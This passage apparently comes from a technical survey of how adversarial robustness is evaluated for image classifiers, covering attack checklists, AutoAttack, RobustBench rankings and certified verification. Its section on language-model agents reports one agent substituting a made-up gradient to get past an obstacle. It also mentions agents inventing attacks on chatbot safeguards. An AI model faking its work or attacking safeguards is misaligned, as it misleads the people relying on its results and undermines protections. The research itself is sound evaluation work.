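At each of 100 steps, the final attack estimated the average slope of the loss from 20,000 random perturbations around the current image, with a standard deviation of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the normally trained k-WTA network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack takes about two million evaluations of the network per image, but making a defence slower to attack does not make it more robust. PGD training without k-WTA keeps an accuracy of about 45% at the same perturbation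 limit, so adding k-WTA removed nearly all the robustness gained from adversarial training. Thermometer encoding had similarly weakened adversarial training.

### A procedure for checking an attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* collects common errors in a long checklist. For a defence with an L∞ limit, its main items amount to this procedure:

1. State the limit, and give the attack the weights and every part of the defence, including any step that processes the image first.
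2. Run PGD and keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this usually takes 100 to 1,000 steps.
3. Repeat the attack from at least ten random starting points, and count an image as a failure if any run succeeds.
4. Raise the limit in stages. Accuracy should never rise, and it should reach 0% when there is no limit.
5. Run FGSM, an attack that only queries the network, and a transfer attack from a similar network. There should be very few images on which any of these succeeds and PGD fails.
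6. On about a hundred images, try a few hundred thousand random perturbations each. They should not find adversarial examples that PGD missed.
7. If the defence is random, fix the random choices and confirm that the attack then succeeds.
8. If a check fails, repair the attack and start again.

The checks work because a larger perturbation limit allows every change that a smaller one does, and access to the weights cannot make an attacker weaker. So if accuracy under attack rises with the limit, or a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, the white-box attack is at fault and its result is not evidence that the defence works.

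*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defence that compresses images before classifying them. The defence fails step 5 because its accuracy was 78.8% under white-box PGD but 48.8% under black-box PGD. Accuracy fell to 1.0% when the attack used BPDA with a second network in place of the compressor.

For L2 attacks, which often don't limit the size of the change, that size provides a similar check. The median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar digit with another label is below 9. This shows, without running a better attack, that DeepFool's median of 9.0 for the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was too large to be right.

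Passing all the checks does not make a test sound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes its checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and notes that some of the strongest defences did not meet every item. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, applied several of the checks to published CIFAR-10 defences. Adversarial Interpolation kept 4% accuracy under PGD with no limit on perturbation size, a clear warning sign because such an attack should reduce accuracy to 0%. Feature Scatter did fall to 0%, and its accuracy at 8/255 was almost the same under PGD (67.5%) as under a query-only attack (67.0%), but AutoAttack lowered it to 39%.

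Doubling the perturbation limit to 16/255 lowered Feature Scatter's accuracy under PGD by only six points, while the nine published defences without signs of masking lost between 26 and 34. This small drop was a subtler sign of masking, and an auditor who looked only for a rise in accuracy would have missed it.

### Planting adversarial examples

Another way to test an attack is to give it a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the defended network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example:

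1. Around a test image, sample many points well inside the perturbation limit and one or more on its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last. Replace that one with a new layer that has two classes.
3. Train the new layer to give the original image and the inside points one label and the edge points the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network. The edge points are adversarial examples within the limit, so an adequate attack should find one.
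5. Try about as many random points as the attack had steps. If random search does nearly as well, the problem is too easy to be informative.

They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen peer-reviewed defences and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. Eleven evaluations failed. No attack had yet broken two of these eleven defences. For one of the two, the original attack found an adversarial example on only 4% of images because a programming error let some of the network's internal statistics keep changing during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 100%. The repaired attack also lowered the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

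The two passes were also misleading. In one evaluation, the attack pushed each image away from the label the network had predicted rather than from the correct label, so when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted problem cannot expose this error because the altered network always labels the original image correctly. The other pass was for Feature Scatter, where random search alone succeeded more than 75% of the time.

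An attack that fails the test is weak, but the defence may be weak too. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences still failed the test, so stronger attacks on those defences probably exist.

### Standard attacks on new designs

AutoAttack avoids many of these errors because it needs no tuning, but it does not adapt to the defence being tested. A recent family of defences adds a "dummy" class for each real one, giving a CIFAR-10 network twenty outputs. Training steers attacked pictures of cats towards "dummy cat", and at test time the classifier reports "dummy cat" as "cat". An ordinary attack tries to make any other output larger than "cat", and the easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", which leaves the reported label unchanged.

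*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a loss that lowers the outputs for the true class and its dummy class together, with more weight on the larger. For a dummy-class network built on PGD training, accuracy at 8/255 was 73.0% under the margin-loss version of CW, 62.7% under PGD and 58.6% under AutoAttack. The new attack lowered it to 32.0% in 100 steps, and to 29.5% in a longer version that also targeted specific wrong classes. Gonçalves and colleagues measured 44.3% under AutoAttack for plain PGD training of a similar network. Compared with that figure, the dummy classes seem to add 14 points under AutoAttack, but accuracy under the longer DAWA attack is about 15 points lower.

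### Audits by language-model agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. They meant automation by fixed procedures, which differs from using a language model that can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can break defences against adversarial examples. It contains 51 implementations of real defences from 46 papers, plus 24 cleaned-up versions written as exercises for students. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it lowers the defence's accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy. In March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer of the exercises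 (54%) but more of the real defences (21%).

The agents worked in four stages, and the results at each stage show where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 of the 51 real defences in a suitable form, got gradients from 22, and completed working FGSM attacks on 13 and working PGD attacks on 11. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agents followed them and never found the remedy. In one case, an agent replaced the awkward part of a defence with an unrelated, made-up gradient. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow.

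These results are out of date. In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and that a combination of agents broke 37%. Models have since become far better at long programming tasks, so current agents would probably break many more. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented white-box attacks on language models, outperforming more than 30 existing methods. Those attacks target chatbots' safeguards, but developing them is similar work, in which the agent changes the attack, measures its success and tries again.

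Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some of the defences in the benchmark or chosen poor settings for them, so breaking one of these implementations does not show whether the published defence works.

### Defences that survive

A failed attack does not prove robustness, so an accuracy of 47% after an audit is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, though it is better supported than the figure in the original paper.

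Repeated failure by different auditors to break a defence is some evidence that it is robust. Later analysis had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences by 2025, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that only adversarial training and its variants had held up over time. Years of attempts to break PGD-trained networks have lowered their accuracy by only a few points.

*Keep It Real* tested compression defences that reconstruct more realistic images and found that they lost little accuracy under adaptive attacks. White-box PGD with the true gradients was the strongest attack or close to it, as one would expect if the defences did not mask gradients. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, however, an attack with substitute gradients sometimes did better, a hint that some masking appears at larger limits.

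A successful audit refutes only the accuracy claimed for a particular network. Tramèr and colleagues accept that some version of the idea behind the defence might still improve robustness.

Many defences are never audited. In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* put the ratio at one paper re-examining earlier defences for every ten proposing new ones. Much of the work in an audit is getting the defence to run. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them. To assemble their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues started with 211 papers that had published code, but could reproduce the defences in only 46.

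## Standard benchmarks and the cost in ordinary accuracy

Audits take a lot of work, so researchers also need a fixed test that anyone can run without designing a new attack. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with preset settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to rank published networks.

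### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, and each one tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, takes 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD then pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack like CW, searches for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong classes. It succeeds only if that change is within the limit.
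4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

In AutoAttack, an image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. On datasets with more classes, AutoAttack uses the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout. Croce and Hein found that its loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running it for longer adds little. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted region, and shrinks it when progress slows:

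1. Take a gradient step of the current size and project the result back within the limit. Move three quarters of the way to that point, and add a quarter of the previous move.
2. Stop to check progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change there.
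4. After halving, continue from the point with the highest loss so far.

The DLR loss solves a different problem. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the logits 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "ship". The cross-entropy loss is about 0.14. If the developer multiplies every logit by 100, the network still returns the same label for every image. But the probability of "cat" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss becomes zero. The network is no more robust, yet an attack on cross-entropy can't make progress. The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another:

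DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max{ zᵢ : i ≠ y } ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. With logits of 500, 300 and 100, the loss is still −0.5 because the factor of 100 cancels. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class has the largest logit. The targeted version in AutoAttack replaces the largest wrong logit with the target's logit, and z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits.

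The CW margin loss doesn't depend on rounded probabilities either, but it grows with the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, attacks using it left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using DLR on the same network, and never more than 5 points lower.

Four CIFAR-10 networks show why AutoAttack needs several attacks. They are the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, a k-WTA network, and two defences from 2019 called Neural Level Sets and Bilateral Adversarial Training. The limit is 8/255 or very close to it:

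| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Neural Level Sets | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| k-WTA | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The logits of the Neural Level Sets network are so large that cross-entropy gradients vanish for almost every pixel, so APGD on that loss finds very few adversarial examples. FAB does not make the k-WTA network misclassify any image it had labelled correctly. On the Bilateral Adversarial Training network, the attacks succeed on partly different images, so accuracy against all of them combined is lower than against any single attack.

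Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one network, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used a PGD attack with 180 restarts.

### RobustBench's rules and rankings

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) restricts its leaderboard to defences that a fixed test can measure reliably. A network must have generally non-zero gradients with respect to its input, always give the same output for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often only obstruct gradient attacks, and testing them properly requires a tailored attack. The rules exclude several defences that Athalye and colleagues audited in 2018. Developers must also have a public paper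 and share the network's weights, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves.

The leaderboard lists two accuracies under attack for each model. The AutoAttack column gives the result of the standard test. The "best known" column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated, with AutoAttack or another attack, and the leaderboard ranks models by this figure.

AutoAttack also warns of possible gradient masking if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient attacks reached. The k-WTA network prompted this rule. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered the network's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. Its true robust accuracy may be far lower still, since the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues broke a different k-WTA network almost completely.

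In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 included these entries:

| Entry | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, largest network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to that network | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Manifold Regularization | 90.84% | 1.35% | 1.35% |
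| Restricting the Hidden Space | 89.16% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | 93.79% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| ClusTR | 91.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Restricting the Hidden Space had reported 32% accuracy under attack, and the original paper on the Jacobian method had reported 15.5%. A reader who relied on clean accuracy and these two papers would have thought both methods offered some protection.

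In *VanillaBench*, a July comparison of robust and ordinary networks, Bunzel (2026) found that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024. For ImageNet, where the usual L∞ limit is 4/255, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.12%, with 78.80% on clean images. The ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.4% on clean images.

### Where a better attack changed the ranking

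MeanSparse takes an already trained network and adds an operation that discards small deviations of internal signals from their average. Under AutoAttack, this seemed to raise the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network by 1.6 points. But when testers ran APGD with BPDA, which works around shattered gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

Two other entries on RobustBench follow the same pattern. One adds MeanSparse to a different network, and the other adds a block based on differential equations, called a Neural ODE:

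| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases, an apparent gain became a loss. For the Neural ODE network, testers simply combined AutoAttack with APGD examples made against the original network, and those examples still fooled the version with the extra block. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because testers looked harder for weaknesses in the additions than in the original networks, whose accuracy figures might also fall under new attacks. Still, a gain of one or two points under AutoAttack is weak evidence that a component helps if it changes how gradients flow through the network.

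The warning about masking is apparently attached to the Neural ODE entry but to neither MeanSparse entry. The warning relies on comparing Square Attack with the gradient attacks, so it can't detect adversarial examples that all of them fail to find. The leading ImageNet entry also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so a tailored attack might lower that figure too.

### Larger networks and more images

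The highest known accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images rose from 44%, for the network of Mądry and colleagues, to 74%. Croce and colleagues noted that the leading entries were still variants of PGD training, with additions such as extra data, early stopping and weight averaging.

Data made a large difference. Several teams trained the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design. RobustBench lists these results:

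| Images added to the CIFAR-10 training set | Year | Clean | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Additional real photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a newer generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two 2020 networks come from the same paper, so comparing them comes closest to a controlled test, and the added photographs raised accuracy under attack by almost nine points. The later rows also differ in training details, but the 2023 network did better with half as many synthetic images as the one above it, which suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) tested this directly by sorting six million synthetic images into ten groups by how closely they resembled real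 ones, then training a ResNet-18 on each group together with the original images. Accuracy under attack differed by up to four points between the most and least realistic groups.

Larger networks also score higher when trained with the same number of synthetic images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports results for three network sizes, each trained with 100 million synthetic images, of 58.5%, 63.4% and 66.1%. The smallest, an 18-layer network, beats the 70-layer network in the first row of the table, which had no added images. The current top entry uses a 94-layer network and 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set.

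### The TRADES loss

A third change, made by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues in their 2019 method TRADES, was to the training loss. TRADES splits the errors under attack into two parts. Clean errors are images that the network mislabels even without an attack. Boundary errors are images that it labels correctly until an attack within the limit changes the label. The network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1% under AutoAttack, for a total of 56.0%.

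TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. The first term trains the network to label clean images correctly. For the second term, an attack searches for the permitted change to the image that most alters the network's own prediction, and training reduces that difference. A larger β gives more weight to stable predictions relative to clean accuracy.

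PGD training teaches the network to give an attacked image the same label as the original. The second term of the TRADES loss does not use the label, so if the network mistakes an unaltered image of a cat for a dog, this term trains it to keep answering "dog" under attack. Only the first term trains it to correct the mistake.

On RobustBench, a TRADES network has 53.08% accuracy under attack, nine points above the PGD-trained network of the same architecture from Mądry and colleagues. Little of this gap seems to come from the difference in loss. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained networks with both methods and kept the best checkpoint from each run. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, TRADES scored about one point higher than PGD training under AutoAttack (51.9% against 51.0%) and two points lower on clean images (85.4% against 87.5%). For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100,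 TRADES was slightly worse on both. Much of the leaderboard gap probably comes from robust overfitting in the older network. A PGD-trained entry from 2020 that used early stopping reached 53.42%, although with a wider network.

### Synthetic images and the test set

Training on hundreds of millions of generated images might make the benchmark easier without making networks equally robust on new photographs. Pan and Yao raise this concern in *FastAT Benchmark* and cite *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence. They also co-wrote that paper, so the two are not independent.

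*Rethinking RobustBench* reports that synthetic images are more similar to the test images than the original training images are, as measured by the features a network extracts. It also reports that the test images that benefit most from synthetic data are the ones with the closest synthetic matches, and that training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can give about the same robustness as training on all of them. Pan and colleagues conclude that networks effectively train on near-duplicates of test images, which may inflate their scores.

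The first two findings have a less worrying explanation. The generators normally learn from the training images, and if they reproduce those kinds of picture well, a very large sample will contain something close to almost any new picture of the same kinds. The test score should then be a fair estimate of how well a network trained on that sample does on other new CIFAR-10 images. The 1% experiment shows which synthetic images are useful. But choosing them by their similarity to the test set gives the network information that ordinary training on synthetic data doesn't use, so the experiment can't show how much the leaderboard figures are inflated.

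A better check would use newly collected photographs of the same ten classes. Croce and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set built to resemble the original, and on other variants. Networks that were more accurate under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 were generally more accurate under attack on the variants too. Most of those networks predate the largest synthetic training sets. Repeating the test with current entries would show whether networks trained on synthetic images lose more accuracy on the new photographs than other networks do.

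### How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench tables. He compared each one with the best ordinary network on the same dataset, and with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. The last column uses only networks for which he found the accuracy of exactly the same architecture:

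| Dataset and limit | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Points below the best ordinary network | Points below a similar architecture | Points below, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

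The comparison with the best ordinary network overstates the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, because it also includes the effects of differences in architecture and data. Comparing networks with the same architecture is fairer, but more than half the matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 and instead used the 95.34% accuracy of a 40-layer network half as wide. If the larger network would have scored higher, the true gap is larger. For CIFAR-100, only ten networks have exact matches, so the smaller gap in the last column may reflect which networks those are.

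The averages also include many old networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the L∞ limit average 93.65% on clean images, six points above the average for the whole table. The top entry, at 93.68%, is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network listed on RobustBench. That gap understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without the top entry's 300 million synthetic images. To measure the effect of adversarial training alone, someone would have to train the same large network on the same images without adversarial perturbations.

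Adversarial training affects accuracy on images degraded by ordinary causes such as fog, as well as on unaltered photographs. In the documentation for the leaderboard's software, Croce and colleagues give an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which improves accuracy on average across many kinds of image damage.

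### Whether the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the trade-off is unavoidable in an artificial task. The earlier example shows why. It has one strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. An L∞ attack can change each feature by up to 0.04, twice the average signal of a weak feature.

1. To be more than 95% accurate on clean inputs, a classifier has to trust the weak features in some cases where the strong feature is wrong.
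2. The attack can shift every weak feature by 0.04, so that together they point to the opposite label. It leaves the strong feature alone.
3. An attacked input whose strong feature is right now looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong.
4. The better the classifier handles those clean inputs, the more often it mislabels the attacked ones.

If clean accuracy is 1 − δ, accuracy under attack is at most δ × 0.95/0.05, or 19δ. A classifier with 98% clean accuracy can have at most 38% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack. Its clean accuracy is three points lower, and in this task no amount of data or computation can close that gap while keeping the same robustness.

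Researchers dispute whether photographs work like this. In the replies discussed earlier, Suggala and colleagues point to the scoring method as a source of the conflict, and Yang and colleagues point to current training methods. The leaderboard also shows that much of the observed loss in clean accuracy was avoidable. With the same architecture, better data raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 93.3% and accuracy under attack from 57.1% to 70.7%, so the earlier network was not at the limit of what is possible. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only shows that some limit can exist, and the remaining gap might be unavoidable.

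Combining the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Two such mixed classifiers on RobustBench, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing, use a robust WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% under attack, and adaptive smoothing has 95.23% and 68.06%. A robust network of the same size, trained with the same number of synthetic images, has 93.25% and 70.69% on its own. Mixing therefore adds about two points of clean accuracy and lowers accuracy under attack by about 1 point with MixedNUTS and 2.6 with adaptive smoothing. This trade is favourable for many uses.

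Wang and colleagues tried to improve both clean accuracy and robustness by training with smaller perturbations on images close to a decision boundary. They defined these as images that the network labels correctly but that an attack can get mislabelled with a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. They chose this method because weakening the training attack on these images could raise clean accuracy and barely affected robustness, while weakening it on other images made the network much less robust.

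It also adds a consistency term. Training makes two randomly edited versions of each image, x₁ and x₂, such as different crops, and attacks both to get x₁′ and x₂′. It then blends the attacked versions and penalises the difference between

f( λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′ ) and λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂)

The network's output on the blend should therefore match the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked versions. Wang and colleagues argue that this lets the output change gradually with a perturbation, as long as the final label stays the same, whereas ordinary adversarial training pushes the network to treat every version alike.

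Compared with PGD training, the method raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. With a WideResNet-28-10, accuracy under attack rose by 0.8 points, but clean accuracy rose by only 0.05 points, far less than the variation between runs.

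## Proofs that no adversarial example exists

When every attack on an image fails, the image may be robust, or the attacks may have missed an adversarial example. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from MNIST. PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts, at an L∞ limit of 0.1, failed to change the network's classification of an 8, but an exhaustive search within the same limit found a version that the network classified as a 2.

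A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's label stays the same for every change to the input within a limit. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a proof doesn't show that the label is right. Certified accuracy, the lower bound on robust accuracy, therefore counts only images that have a proof and that the network labels correctly. It can be very close to accuracy under attack. One small network on RobustBench, trained to make proofs easy, has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. For ordinary PGD-trained networks, certified accuracy is often close to zero.

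### Splitting a network into linear cases

Most image networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. An exact verifier uses this as follows:

1. Write the network's layers and the perturbation limit as linear equations and inequalities. Add the condition that some wrong class has a logit at least as large as the correct one.
2. Pick a ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one where it passes its input on and one where it outputs zero.
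3. Keep splitting. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the whole network is linear, and a standard solver can tell whether any image meets all the conditions.
4. If some case has a solution, that solution is an adversarial example. If no case has one, no adversarial example exists.

The number of cases doubles with each ReLU, so a network with 72 ReLUs has about 5 × 10²¹ cases. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier of the same name that avoids most of the case splits. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear problems. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the verifier temporarily allows input and output values that violate the ReLU function, fixes these violations as it runs, and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. The verification problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can still take exponential time in the worst case.

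### The smallest adversarial change, computed exactly

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to measure how much PGD training really helps. They trained a small MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy, and a PGD-trained version of it. They then took ten test images and tried to turn each into each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 problems per network:

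1. Run CW to find an adversarial example with the target label. Its distance from the original is an upper bound on the smallest distance, and zero is the lower bound.
2. Ask Reluplex whether an adversarial example exists within a distance halfway between the bounds.
3. If it finds one, lower the upper bound. If it proves there is none, raise the lower bound.
4. Repeat until the bounds are within 0.001 of each other.

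Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 problems for the ordinary network and 81 for the PGD-trained one. On the 35 problems it finished for both, PGD training raised the average L∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Gradient masking can't explain this gain, because the proofs do not depend on an attack succeeding.

In seven of the 35 problems, however, the smallest distance fell by an average of 12.8%. Each problem concerns one image and one target digit, so a smaller change could be enough to get an image classified as a 3 even if its nearest adversarial example across all target digits moved further away.

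The factor of 4.2 may also be too high for the full set of problems. Reluplex tended to finish the ordinary network's easier cases, where CW's average distance was 0.042, compared with 0.063 over all 90. Using the closest example found before each search ended gives averages of 0.061 and 0.203 over all 90 problems, a factor of 3.3, though many of those distances are not proven minimums.

The exact search found adversarial examples that were on average about 12% closer than CW's for the ordinary network and 11% closer for the PGD-trained one, so PGD training had not simply made CW less effective. But in many cases the true minimum distance was 30% to 40% smaller than CW's, because CW had started by moving away from the closest example and settled on a more distant one. Random starting points did not help much. Such errors matter near a perturbation limit. If the closest adversarial example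 is at distance 0.095 and CW only finds one at 0.106, a tester using a limit of 0.1 will wrongly count the image as robust.

The study shows that PGD training can produce real robustness, but it used only ten images and a very small network, so we can't infer how much robustness to expect elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues argued that a defence that doesn't work on large datasets would probably fail a small test like this too. Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because MNIST networks can rely on pixel thresholding.

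### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a much faster way to look for a proof. It calculates a range of possible values for every neuron, one layer at a time, and Gowal and colleagues put its cost at about two ordinary passes through the network. If a neuron has weights wᵢ and bias b, and each input lies within rᵢ of a central value μᵢ, then its output before the ReLU has

centre = Σ wᵢμᵢ + b and radius = Σ |wᵢ| rᵢ

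The three-input classifier from earlier sections can be treated as a single neuron with weights (1, −2, 3) and no bias. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the centre of the score's range is 0.4. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, the radius is 0.05 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.3, so the score stays between 0.1 and 0.7. This proves that no permitted change can alter the label, because the score is always positive. With a limit of 0.1, the range is −0.2 to 1.0, which includes negative scores, so the proof fails. If a ReLU follows the neuron, that range becomes 0 to 1.0, and the next layer's range is calculated from it.

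Interval arithmetic gives an exact range for one neuron, but its ranges become too wide deeper in a network because it treats a neuron's inputs as independent. A robust network can therefore fail this test. For example, suppose two neurons both compute the score above, with a limit of 0.05, and a third subtracts one from the other. The third neuron's output is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6.

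Bounds also speed up exact verification. In the example, a ReLU after the neuron always passes its input on at a limit of 0.05, so the verifier needn't split it. At 0.1, it might have to. Modern verifiers compute quick bounds (usually tighter than IBP's), split one of the undecided ReLUs and compute the bounds again for each case. They stop at a time limit, often 10 to 17 minutes per image, and count the image as uncertified if they haven't found a proof by then. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found that a time limit of 100 seconds was enough to identify the best CIFAR-10 networks. For one training method, this limit cut the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

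### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that works for networks of any size. Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing network f. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, and g returns the class that f is most likely to give. Suppose f returns class A with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A for every change with an L2 length below

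R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

With two classes, the proof goes as follows:

1. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy images by δ.
2. Consider every classifier that returns A with probability p_A on the original cloud. The one that loses the most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
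3. After the shift, that classifier returns A with probability Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).
4. This is more than half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since f can't do worse, g still returns A.

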